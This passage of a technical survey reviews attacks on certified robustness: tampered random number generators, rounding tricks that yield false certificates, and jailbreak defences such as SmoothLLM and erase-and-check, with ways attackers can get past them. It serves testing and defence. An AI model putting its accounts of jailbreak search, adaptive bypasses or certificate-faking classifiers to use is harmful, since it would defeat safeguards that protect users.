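In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) consider an attacker who can change the random number generator itself. In a precedent from cryptography, the US National Security Agency promoted a generator with a hidden weakness, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its software libraries.

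Dahiya and colleagues targeted PCG64, the default random number generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. NumPy turns each random 64-bit whole number into a Gaussian number. Eight of the bits select a layer of the bell curve, one sets the sign, and the other 55 fix the position within the layer. One attack changed the sign bit so that some negative numbers became positive, and another changed the layer bits so that some numbers moved towards zero. A third attack, on the position bits, had much less effect.

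They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies each, then compared the radii with those from the unaltered random number generator. The shares below cover only images that got the same label both times.

| Change to the generator | Radius more than 1.5 times too large | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Every negative number made positive | 28% of images | 81 times |
| One negative number in five made positive | 9% | 18 times |
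| Every number moved towards zero | 26% | 41 times |
| One number in five moved towards zero | 7% | 6 times |

The 81-fold increase is less serious than it sounds, because no radius can exceed 0.80 with these settings, so the original radius must have been below 0.01. This version of the attack reduced the number of correct answers from 374 to 314 out of 500, which a defender with earlier results would probably notice. The versions that change one number in five are harder to spot. With the sign change, 363 of the 374 correct answers stayed correct.

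Dahiya and colleagues did not search for adversarial images inside the enlarged radii. They rely on an earlier attack by Cohen and colleagues on a smoothed ImageNet classifier. That attack succeeded on 17% of images when allowed perturbations of up to 1.5 times the certified radius, and on 53% when allowed up to twice the radius. The results suggest that many of the enlarged radii are false, though the attack used a different dataset.

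### Which tests noticed

NIST publishes a suite of 15 statistical tests for random bits. Dahiya and colleagues ran each test 1,000 times, and by NIST's standard a good generator should pass at least 980 runs. With a million bits per run, three of the tests detected every altered generator. When one negative number in five had changed sign, the generator passed only 299 runs of the simplest of these tests, which compares the number of ones and zeros. But NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for these three tests, and the two subtlest changes became clearly visible only above 100,000 bits.

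A rough calculation shows why the test needs so many bits. About half of the numbers are negative, so the attack changes one bit in every tenth number, or one bit in 640. In a million bits, it turns about 1,560 ones into zeros, while the number of ones normally varies by about 500 by chance. In 100,000 bits, it changes only about 156, which is roughly equal to the chance variation of about 158.

Tests on the Gaussian numbers are far more sensitive to this attack. About 60% of the numbers are positive, which is obvious after 1,000 numbers. The change that moves one number in five towards zero is harder to detect. A single Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for a Gaussian distribution, missed it with 5,000 numbers. When Dahiya and colleagues repeated six such tests 1,000 times each and counted the failures, five detected the change with samples of 100 to 1,000 numbers. The sixth needed samples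 of 10,000, and at 100,000 it also rejected the unaltered generator. A tester should therefore run the same tests on a trusted generator for comparison.

No statistical test can show that a generator is safe from an attacker who knows its seed. Dahiya and colleagues describe PCG64 as cryptographically secure, but the tests check only whether its numbers look random, and a perfectly predictable sequence can pass them. A tampered generator could also produce normal output whenever someone tests it.

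### A false certificate from rounding

Adding noise to an input leaves traces of the original value even when the random number generator has not been tampered with, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that uses these traces to tell which input a noisy copy came from.

The idea is easier to see on an imaginary computer that keeps three significant digits. The classifier takes a number, subtracts 0.824, adds 0.824 back, and checks whether the result equals the original number.

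| | Copy of the input 0.824 | Copy of the input 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Input plus noise, rounded | 0.836 | 0.0123 |
| After subtracting 0.824, rounded | 0.012 | −0.812 |
| After adding 0.824, rounded | 0.836 | 0.012 |
| Same as before? | Yes | No |

The subtraction removes the fourth decimal place from the noisy copy of 0, but the copy of 0.824 had already lost that digit when the program added the noise.

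Voráček and Hein ran this classifier on an ordinary computer with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies. For the input 210/255, or about 0.824, every copy passed the check, which gives a certified radius of 1.9 with the Clopper–Pearson bound. The input 0 is within that radius, at a distance of 0.82, so by the theorem at least 98% of its copies should have passed. Only 46% did, so the smoothed classifier gives 0 the other label and the certificate is false.

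The same trick works on images. Voráček and Hein built a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, divided into two groups of classes. It gets a certificate of radius 3 for every image, even though each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The classifier needs only standard network layers. A company could combine it with a normal network, and the combination would get excellent certificates on a known test set and behave like the normal network on all other inputs.

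Rounding doesn't seem to distort the certificates of ordinary networks much. When Voráček and Hein repaired the procedure and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with a published network, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points at any radius. So the old certificates are probably close to correct for models that weren't designed to exploit rounding, but they don't protect against a supplier who wants to cheat.

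The repair relies on images having only 256 levels per value. The program works out in advance, to as many digits as necessary, how likely each rounded noisy value is. It then draws one of these values directly using random whole numbers, instead of adding noise to the image. The base classifier receives only whole levels, so it has no extra digits to use. With this repair, the certified radius in the example falls to 0.6, which is less than the distance between the two inputs. The method still needs fair random bits, so it does not protect against a tampered random number generator.

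Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds with the repair and 9.82 without it. For ImageNet, with 10,000 copies instead of 100,000, the times were 8.67 and 8.65 seconds. But these times depend on reusing one set of noise for every image. With new noise for each image, the repaired method took 31.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 129 on ImageNet.

Reusing noise across a test set is acceptable if the defender fixes the model and the images before drawing the noise. Each certificate's error rate is then unchanged, though one unlucky draw can make many certificates false at once. A live service should draw new noise, because attackers can exploit reused noise in the same way as a known seed.

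### Rounding at the edge of a certified region

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for rounding errors in the certificates of models that nobody had designed to exploit such errors. Their simplest target was a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. The exact certified radius is the input's distance to that boundary, so rounding it up even in the last digit makes the certificate false. The attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries thousands of neighbouring points that differ only in their last digits.

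They also tested two verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network's label is constant throughout a region. One, β-CROWN, calculates bounds layer by layer, and the other uses a commercial mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver. For each image, they first found an adversarial example by moving in steps of 0.00001, then ran the verifier on the region around the image that extended exactly as far as that example. A correct verifier would not certify this region, because it contains a known counterexample.

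| Target | False certificates, ordinary measurement | False certificates, strict measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | Up to 23.2% | Up to 0.16% |
| β-CROWN, network with one hidden node | 2.6% | Not tested |
| MIP, normally trained network | 15.8% | Not tested |
| MIP, network with only positive weights | 60.8% | Not tested |

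The two columns differ because computing the length of a change also involves rounding. The ordinary measurement can slightly underestimate the length, while the strict one uses a guaranteed upper limit. Most of the violations for linear classifiers disappeared under the strict measurement, so the rates for the verifiers may also be too high.

The rates also don't measure how far off the certificates were. In one MNIST example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the attack succeeded with a perturbation of length 333.6087764918924, a difference too small to be useful to an attacker.

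Defenders cannot solve the problem in general by subtracting a fixed constant from every radius. Jin and colleagues show this with a linear classifier whose radius is more than 10¹⁶ and has a rounding error of about 1,000. The relative error in that example is tiny, but a margin proportional to the radius could also fail, because subtracting two large and nearly equal numbers can leave a small result that consists mostly of rounding error.

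Jin and colleagues' repair uses interval arithmetic. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, and reports the lower limit of the radius. For random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. They do not report how much longer it takes, and leave its use in network verifiers to future work. Voráček and Hein note that some verifiers already account for rounding.

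Jin and colleagues also attacked smoothed MNIST classifiers and report success on up to 21.1% of certified images. This figure is weak evidence about rounding because they tried 1,000 altered versions of each image and counted a single wrong answer as a success, while the classifier used only 100 noisy copies. With 10,000 copies, the success rate at the same noise level fell to 4.8%, which suggests that many of the earlier successes were due to chance.

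### Checks in order

A tester can start with checks that need no neural network and leave the expensive ones until last:

1. Run the smoothing certification code on a two-class linear classifier. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing doesn't change such a classifier's answers and that the radius formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. With α = 0.001, the reported radius should exceed that distance in at most about 10 of 10,000 runs. Giving every input value the same weight makes this check very sensitive to biased noise. If one negative number in five becomes positive, each noise value shifts by 0.16σ on average, and over 3,072 values the shifts add up to about 9σ in the direction of the boundary.
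2. Find out who sets the seed, and when. If several processes share the work, check that their seeds differ. Ten processes with the same seed would turn 100,000 copies into 10,000 distinct ones, and a unanimous vote would then justify a radius of only 3.20σ.
3. Test the Gaussian numbers as well as the raw bits, with many repeated tests and a trusted generator for comparison. Then certify some of the images again with noise from an independent generator. The radii should differ only by sampling error.
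4. Certify the rounding example of Voráček and Hein at the input 210/255. Any radius above 0.82 is false. Use the same number format as the deployed system, since rounding errors are around 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 10⁻⁴ in half precision.
5. Give any verifier a set of inputs with known adversarial examples, and ask it to certify regions that contain them. Place some counterexamples at the edge and others well inside. A false certificate at the edge may be a rounding error, but one with a counterexample well inside points to a more serious fault.
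6. For a partition-and-vote defence, train an honest group twice with the same data and seed, and check that its votes stay the same, as the proof requires. The certificate itself uses only whole numbers, but adding decimals in a different order can change the rounding during training.
7. Attack the deployed system inside its certified regions. For smoothing, repeat any successful attack with many more noisy copies, to find out whether the ideal classifier's label changed or the service was merely unlucky.

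## Prompt defences whose guarantees assume how attacks behave

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. Several defences against jailbreaks adapt randomised smoothing by taking a vote over altered copies of the prompt. Some have guarantees, but these often depend on how attacks behave as well as on what the attacker is allowed to do.

### Edits and meaning

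Image certificates rely on pixel values being numbers, but a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* that Gaussian noise is not well defined for such inputs, so the usual ℓ2 radius isn't either.

A defender can count changed characters or tokens instead, but the count is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse an instruction. A paraphrase can keep the meaning while replacing every word, which puts it outside a certificate for five edits.

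Small changes are also a less natural limit for prompts than for images. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot doesn't need to make the changes imperceptible. The added text can be longer than the original request.

A chatbot returns free text instead of a label, so smoothing defences need a judge, usually a list of keywords or another model, to sort responses into harmful and harmless. Their guarantees apply to the judge's verdict, so a harmful response that the judge misses counts as a success for the defence.

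### A vote over garbled copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that GCG jailbreaks are brittle. GCG uses an automated search to find a suffix, usually gibberish, that makes the model comply with a harmful request. Randomly changing a small percentage of the suffix's characters often reduces the attack's success rate by more than a factor of ten.

SmoothLLM uses this brittleness as follows:

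1. Make N copies of the prompt and replace a random share q of the characters in each. The defence doesn't know where a suffix might be, so it alters the whole prompt.
2. Give each copy to the model, and have the judge decide whether the response is harmful.
3. If more than half of the responses are harmful, return one of the harmful ones. Otherwise return one of the harmless ones.

The guarantee assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change, and succeeds otherwise. The rest is counting. Let the prompt have m characters, of which m_S are in the suffix, and let the defence replace M of them. The chance that a single copy defeats the attack is the chance that at least k replacements land in the suffix:

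α = Σ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), summed over i from k to the smaller of M and m_S.

The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies defeat the attack, which has probability

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

The table applies these formulas to a prompt of 168 characters with a 95-character suffix, the average lengths that Robey and colleagues give for attacks on Llama 2. The figures are calculated as if every replacement differed from the original character. In practice about one in a hundred is the same, so the true figures are slightly lower.

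| Characters replaced | k | Success with 1 copy | With 5 copies | With 11 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (8 characters) | 2 | 98.7% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5 | 51.3% | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| 5% | 8 | 0.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% (16 characters) | 5 | 99.2% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 8 | 79.5% | 93.8% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 10 | 40.9% | 33.3% | 26.7% |

More copies help only if the attack fails on a single copy more than half the time. Otherwise, the vote makes the attack more likely to succeed. The guarantee also depends heavily on k, dropping from 98.7% at k = 8 to 26.7% at k = 10 when 10% of characters are replaced and 11 copies are used.

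The defender can compensate for a larger k by replacing more characters, but this makes ordinary prompts harder to understand. With 5% of characters replaced and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 64.3%. Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that answers the unaltered prompt whenever the vote classifies it as harmless. In their tests, this preserved performance on instruction-following tasks and gave similar robustness.

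### When the attack isn't brittle

SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that an attack prompt stops working after k changes. This is an assumption about how the attack behaves, whereas a limit on the attacker's budget, such as 100 malicious clients, restricts what the attacker may do. An attacker who knows the defence can look for a prompt that still works after k changes without breaking any stated rule. Image smoothing relies instead on votes measured on the actual input.

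Attacks that don't fit the assumption already existed. PAIR uses one language model to reword a request until another complies, so its prompts rely on their meaning rather than on an exact string of characters. In tests by Robey and colleagues, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate on the model Vicuna from 58% to 1%, but reduced PAIR's only from 82% to 47%. On GPT-4, PAIR's success rate fell from 50% to 25%.

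*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, November 2025) proposed a weaker assumption, under which an attack may still succeed after at least k of the suffix's characters change, but with probability at most ε. The chance that a single copy defeats the attack is then at least (1 − ε) times the sum for α above.

They estimated ε by changing different numbers of characters in GCG and PAIR prompts. Success rates declined gradually and levelled off above zero, so no strict value of k fitted the data. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, the success rate after k changes was roughly

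0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The attack's success rate falls below 5% when at least k = 6 characters of its suffix are changed. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, the defence replaces 24 characters of a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix. At least six replacements land in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so a single copy defeats the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 93%. Three copies raise this to 98.6%, which exceeds the example's target of 95%, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest using ten.

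These figures are reliable only if ε is accurate. If a new attack survived six or more changes 60% of the time, the guarantee with ten copies would drop from over 99.9% to about 34%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their fitted curves may not generalise to other attacks and models, and that a defender would have to refit them for each threat. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models and found that PAIR's success rate declined more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher rate.

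The fitted curve has a problem even for known attacks, because it averages over many suffixes while the definition applies to each suffix separately. An average survival rate of 5% may include a few suffixes that nearly always survive, and an attacker can find these by running the defence themselves and testing suffixes against it. Under the threat model, the attacker can't see the random seed or react to the copies within a single query, but they can still prepare this way.

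A fit to known attacks therefore predicts only how similar attacks will behave. It can help a defender choose q and N, but it cannot bound the success of an attacker who uses a different kind of attack. Even if the 95% figure is correct, it applies to a single submission, and an attacker who keeps resubmitting the same prompt is more likely to succeed at least once.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, avoid choosing a k, but their guarantee has a similar gap. Their defence garbles each copy and then repairs it, for instance by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing. The repair step builds on *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), which smooths over changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. The theorem states that the vote fails with probability at most β if each copy leads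 to a refusal with probability of at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/β) / 2N).

For ten copies and β = 5%, the theorem requires each copy to lead to a refusal at least 89% of the time. An exact calculation shows that 70% is enough, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight. The more serious limitation is that the theorem takes the refusal rate as given, even though an attacker tries to lower it.

Lin and colleagues assume that the refusal rate rises at least in proportion to the share of the prompt that is garbled. They call the slope a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast a quantity can change, without guaranteeing that it changes at all. An attacker can look for prompts on which extra garbling hardly increases the refusal rate.

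### Guarantees for inserted and replaced text

Kumar and colleagues instead limit what the attacker may add. Their defence, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. Against added suffixes of up to d tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, then delete the last two, and so on up to d.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

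If the attacker adds 12 tokens to a harmful request and d is 20, one of the versions is the original request, so the defence rejects the attacked prompt whenever the filter classifies the original request as harmful. This holds for any 12 tokens, however the attacker found them.

Certified accuracy on harmful prompts is then the filter's accuracy on those prompts without an attack. This accuracy was 92% on 520 harmful prompts when Llama 2 acted as the filter, and 100% on 120 prompts with a smaller model trained for the task. A perfect score on 120 prompts supports a true accuracy of at least 97.5%, with 95% confidence.

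The amount of computation depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 50-token prompt and d = 20, the defence needs 21 checks if the additions are all at the end, about 800 if they form one block anywhere in the prompt, and about 10¹⁴ if they can be scattered. With the smaller filter, guarding against just six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

Every check is also another chance to reject a harmless prompt. When set to protect against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the defence accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with the smaller filter. Kumar and colleagues don't certify safe prompts against attack, because users have little reason to make their own prompts look harmful. But if the prompt includes web pages or emails, an outsider could add text to force a refusal, and that text only has to make one of the versions the defence checks look harmful.

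The certificate assumes that removing the right tokens leaves the original request intact, word for word. It doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, a case Kumar and colleagues leave to future work. A tester can at least check whether an attack meets this assumption by comparing the original prompt with the altered one.

Cheng and colleagues aim to defend against replaced tokens too, using ablation (hiding part of the input). Their defence makes copies of the prompt, hides a random share of the user's tokens in each, and takes a vote across the copies. It leaves the developer's instructions intact. They also train the model to judge prompts from the remaining tokens.

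Suppose the user's text has n tokens, each copy keeps s of them, and the attacker replaces r. A copy contains none of the replaced tokens with probability

ρ = C(n − r, s) / C(n, s).

Those copies give the same answer as before, and in the worst case all the others change from the winning answer to the runner-up. The winner's lead must therefore exceed 2(1 − ρ), as with FLCert-P's random groups of clients. This certificate is valid however the attacker chose the replacements.

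The paper's proof derives this condition, but its theorem and algorithm use a weaker one, a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ. A counterexample shows that the weaker condition is wrong. Suppose each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, all copies of the original prompt lead to a refusal, and one replaced token makes the model comply whenever it appears. That token appears in 70% of the copies, so the majority changes from refusal to compliance. The weaker condition would still certify the refusal, because the original lead is 1 and it requires only more than 0.4.

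Under the correct condition, a copy must keep fewer than half of the tokens to certify even one replacement, because the lead cannot exceed 1. The table compares this limit with the reported results. The middle column assumes a unanimous vote and a long prompt.

| Tokens kept | Reported median certified replacements | Most the proof allows | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
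| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens, but the proof certifies nothing at that setting. At settings where it certifies several replacements, the model loses about half of its accuracy.

The reported certificates have other problems. At 70%, the paper reports an average of 14.6 certified replacements against GCG, but even the weaker condition could certify at most seven with the paper's 100,000 samples. The text gives SmoothLLM's certified accuracy as 4.2%, while the table lists it as 62.1% and gives 4.2 as the average radius. The paper's threat model includes insertions and deletions, but the proof covers only replacements because it compares prompts position by position, and one token inserted at the start would shift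 all the others.

### How the tests treated adaptive attackers

Robey and colleagues prove that SmoothLLM has no gradient and conclude that an attacker cannot adapt GCG to it directly. They then attack a similar defence, which has a gradient because it changes tokens instead of characters, and try the resulting prompts on SmoothLLM. These prompts were no more successful than ordinary GCG prompts. This is some evidence that a better GCG suffix is hard to find, but the test didn't include attacks based on meaning, which SmoothLLM handles worst.

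Kumar and colleagues tested a faster version of erase-and-check that runs the filter on a random selection of the shortened prompts. This version has no certificate, because it may skip the prompt from which the whole adversarial suffix has been erased. When it checked 30% of the shortened prompts, it detected more than 90% of attacked prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. But the test was non-adaptive, because the attack targeted only the filter and did not account for the deletions.

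Cheng and colleagues report that ablation that kept 70% of the tokens reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, and those of two other attacks, TAP and AutoDAN, from about 70% to 1.5% or less. They describe no attack designed to counter the vote or the hiding of tokens. Because the certificate is in doubt, these results show only how the defence performs against known attacks.

Lin and colleagues ran an adaptive test using PAIR against the defended model. They used only PAIR because, they argued, attacks that need a gradient cannot adapt to a defence without one. Attackers have often got round this by approximating the gradient, as Robey and colleagues tried to do. The table gives attack success rates against the strongest version of the defence. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack combines several jailbreak strategies.

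| Model | PAIR, non-adaptive | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN-Turbo, non-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 20% | 22% | 38% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 12% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 16% | 31% |

Adapting PAIR added at most four points, and on three of the four models the adapted version did much worse than an attack that was not adapted to the defence. The adaptive column is therefore a poor estimate of the worst case. An adaptive version of AutoDAN-Turbo would be the obvious next test.

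In the same experiments, adaptive PAIR succeeded against SmoothLLM on Vicuna 60% of the time, compared with 52% for the non-adaptive version. Against erase-and-check, adapting PAIR raised its success rate from 6% to 12%, and AutoDAN-Turbo reached 37%. Both attacks can reword the request, so they can succeed without contradicting the certificate of Kumar and colleagues, which covers only a limited number of added tokens.

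All of these models are old by 2026 standards, so the success rates may not apply to current models. Weak testing is a more general problem. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the 12 published prompt defences they examined.

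## Measuring and reporting the robustness that remains

Reports on robust models usually give two numbers, accuracy on unaltered inputs and accuracy under a standard attack, as *VanillaBench* (2026) notes in its comparison of 186 adversarially trained image classifiers. Neither number measures accuracy under a better attack, or the accuracy that no attack could remove. A tester also needs adaptive attacks and a certificate to report residual robustness.

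### The procedure

1. Fix the threat model and the attack size, and decide how to count abstentions. For a randomised defence, also decide how many times the attacker may submit each finished input.
2. Draw the test inputs at random from data that the defender has not used to choose the model or its settings.
3. Record which inputs the defended model classifies correctly without an attack.
4. Run a standard attack.
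5. Run attacks built for this defence.
6. Count an input as broken if any of these attacks breaks it.
7. Certify the same inputs at the same attack size, using the same measure of distance.

For images, the standard attack is usually AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts: two versions of PGD, FAB, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when AutoAttack's designers tried it on more than 50 defended models, accuracy was lower than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. AutoAttack is a good baseline, but running it unchanged is a non-adaptive test. For step 5, Carlini and colleagues advise asking why the defence might stop existing attacks from working well, then changing the attacks to get round that.

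The tester may tune the attacks on the test inputs. An adversarial input counts however the tester found it, so tuning can only bring the measured accuracy under attack closer to the true figure. But the defender should not choose a model for its results on these inputs, because it will probably do worse on others.

Step 6 needs some care with randomised defences, because each extra attack gives the defence another chance to misclassify an input by luck. The tester should therefore save the finished inputs and classify them again with fresh noise, using only the number of attempts fixed in step 1.

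In step 6, a poisoning attacker can choose a different attack for each test input. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) reports certified accuracy under the same assumption. If the attacker has to poison the data once for the whole test set, the tester should instead report the accuracy under the single attack that lowers it most.

### A worked report

Suppose a tester evaluates a deterministic classifier on 1,000 images. The classifier abstains when its two highest scores are too close, and abstentions count as failures. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 2/255. The classifier is correct on 760 images without an attack and on 590 under AutoAttack.

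The tester then builds two adaptive attacks. One tries to produce a wrong label with a score high enough to avoid abstention, and leaves 552 correct answers. The other tries to force an abstention, and leaves 548. The two attacks break partly different sets of images, so only 530 images survive both, and AutoAttack breaks none of those. A verifier certifies 480 images.

| What happened to the image | Images |
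|---|---|
| Wrong or no answer without an attack | 240 |
| Broken by AutoAttack | 170 |
| Broken only by the adaptive attacks | 60 |
| Neither broken nor certified | 50 |
| Certified | 480 |

The adaptive drop is 59% − 53%, or 6 points. Residual robustness is between 48% and 53%, which leaves 5 points undecided.

These limits hold for the 1,000 images tested, but for new images from the same source, the tester has to allow for sampling error. The 95% confidence interval is 44.9% to 51.1% for certified accuracy and 49.9% to 56.1% for accuracy under attack. The lower end of the first interval and the upper end of the second give a range of 44.9% to 56.1% for true robust accuracy, with at least 95% confidence.

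The estimate of the adaptive drop is more precise than these intervals might suggest, because both accuracies come from the same images. The two results differ on 60 images, which gives an interval of about 4.6 to 7.7 points for the drop. Treating the results as separate samples would give 1.7 to 10.3 points.

The rule for scoring abstentions can change the results by more than the adaptive attacks did. Suppose the classifier abstains on 40 images without an attack, 70 under AutoAttack and 90 under the adaptive attacks.

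| Abstentions count as | No attack | AutoAttack | Adaptive attacks | Adaptive drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 76.0% | 59.0% | 53.0% | 6.0 points |
| Nothing (left out) | 79.2% | 63.4% | 58.2% | 5.2 points |
| Successes | 80.0% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 4.0 points |

The last row probably overstates the defence's robustness further, because one of the attacks was trying to cause abstentions. An attacker who gained nothing from abstentions would aim only for wrong labels and might turn some of the 90 abstentions into errors. Comparing the 62% with the certified 48% would also be wrong, because the certificate here rules out abstentions as well as wrong labels.

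The published result could then read: "Between 48% and 53% of answers on 1,000 randomly drawn images stay correct when an attacker who knows the model and its abstention rule can change each pixel value by up to 2/255. Abstentions count as failures. AutoAttack alone left 59% correct. For new images from the same source, the range is 45% to 56% with 95% confidence."

### A loose certificate or a weak attack?

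Each of the 50 undecided images is either robust, but the proof was too weak to show it, or vulnerable, but the attacks were too weak to show it. The number of undecided images doesn't show which is true, but further tests can.

The easiest check on an attack is to give it more steps and more random restarts. If accuracy keeps falling, the attack had not finished. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case, in which networks trained against a single-step attack continue to resist it while their accuracy under PGD drops to about 0%. A plateau in accuracy is weaker evidence that the attack has finished, because an attack can also stall after moving in a useless direction.

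With a randomised defence, the tester should also keep doubling the number of noise samples per attack step until accuracy stops falling. If a smoothed classifier's certified radius is close to the largest that its sample size allows, certifying with more noise samples may reduce the share of inputs that are neither certified nor successfully attacked, without changing the model.

Another test is to increase the attack size until accuracy reaches zero. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each value by up to 0.5 can turn every photograph into the same plain grey square. Any classifier can then be right on at most one class, or 10% of the images if there are ten equally common classes. If accuracy under attack is higher than this, the attack is failing, and its results at smaller sizes are also doubtful.

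Exact verification can determine whether individual inputs are robust, at least for small networks. Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves that an input is robust or finds an adversarial example. Suppose the tester runs it on the 50 undecided images and it proves 30 robust, breaks 12 and runs out of time on 8. Certified accuracy rises to 51.0% because the original proof was too loose for 30 images, and accuracy under attack falls to 51.8% because the original attacks were too weak to break 12.

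Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that exact verification of difficult cases often remains infeasible within a reasonable computing budget. A tester can still use it on a smaller network of the same design to check whether the attack finds the adversarial examples that the verifier proves exist. For votes over groups, a tester can make the same check by calculating exactly how many label flips each group needs.

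### Perceptual hashes far beyond their certificates

A perceptual hash turns an image into a short code, so that similar images get similar codes. Online platforms use these hashes to recognise copies of harmful or copyrighted images, and an attacker tries to alter an image until it no longer matches. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) protect eight such hashes in two ways. Before publishing an image, the defender changes it slightly to make later copies easier to match. When someone uploads an image, the defender applies randomised smoothing to the comparison, adding noise to both the upload and the stored original.

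The average certified ℓ2 radius is about 0.3 for every hash. Each image has 786,432 values, so this radius covers a change of one step out of 255 in about 5,800 values, or 0.7% of them. The attacks made changes at least 130 times as large as the radius. The table shows how often white-box attacks evaded a match, with 300 pairs of images per hash.

| Attack limit (ℓ2) | Typical change per value at the limit | Average success | Success on the weakest hash |
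|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 of 255 steps | 0.09% | 0.7% |
| 90 | 26 steps | 4.6% | 32.0% |
| 180 | 52 steps | 30.8% | 98.3% |

At a limit of 40, the attacks left almost every match intact, but the certificates guaranteed none of them, so the true robustness could be anywhere from 0% to nearly 100%.

The certificates are probably very loose. With σ = 0.10, 5,000 noisy comparisons and a 0.1% error rate, no certified radius can exceed 0.2993, and the average for seven of the eight hashes is exactly 0.2993. The noise level and sample size therefore set the limit. The hashes may be robust at much larger radii, but certificates computed with these settings could not show it.

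There are also signs that the attacks were weak. Sun and colleagues state that the white-box attacker knows the defence, but they describe averaging over noise draws only for the defender's changes to the published image, not for the attack. Although the attack stops as soon as it succeeds, and most of the unprotected hashes failed on every image at a limit of 40, the average change at the highest limit was 179.2. Much of that length may be noise from the attack's random starting point. The defence already adds noise of length 89 to each image, so random noise is a poor use of the change the attacker is allowed.

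One of the eight hashes, C-PDQ, matched 100% of the unrelated pairs tested. Its 0% evasion rate and maximum certified radius are meaningless, because a system that always returns "match" would get both. Excluding C-PDQ raises average attack success at the highest limit from 30.8% to 35.2%.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that existing attacks may miss the worst directions and that stronger ones could find them. A better test would start from the unaltered image, average over the noise, and record the smallest change that defeats the majority vote. It would also raise the limit on the size of the change to 443, which is enough to turn any of these images plain grey. If a hash still matches at that size, either the attack is broken or the hash, like C-PDQ, matches everything.

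### Traffic signs with an untested middle

A study of traffic signs also leaves a large share of images undecided, neither certified nor broken by the attack, and here a weak attack is the more obvious explanation. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) test a defence called PatchCleanser against a square patch covering 2.4% of the image. The defence classifies the image repeatedly with one or two parts hidden, and certifies it if the label is right for all 666 choices of what to hide.

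Saxena and colleagues' best model had a certified accuracy of 60.0% on 2,000 images and 85.7% accuracy under attack, which leaves its robustness undecided across a gap of 25.7 points. But they list among their limitations that the attack optimised each patch to fool the undefended classifier, at one random position.

A tester could use the certification results to build a stronger attack. When an image fails certification, the tester knows which pairs of masks lead to a wrong label. The tester can put the patch under one mask of such a pair and optimise it to produce the same wrong label under every mask that leaves it visible. PatchCleanser may then reject the correct label it gets from hiding the patch, because that label changes when the second mask is added. Until someone tries this attack, 85.7% is a very optimistic estimate of residual robustness.

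### Certified training, where the figures nearly meet

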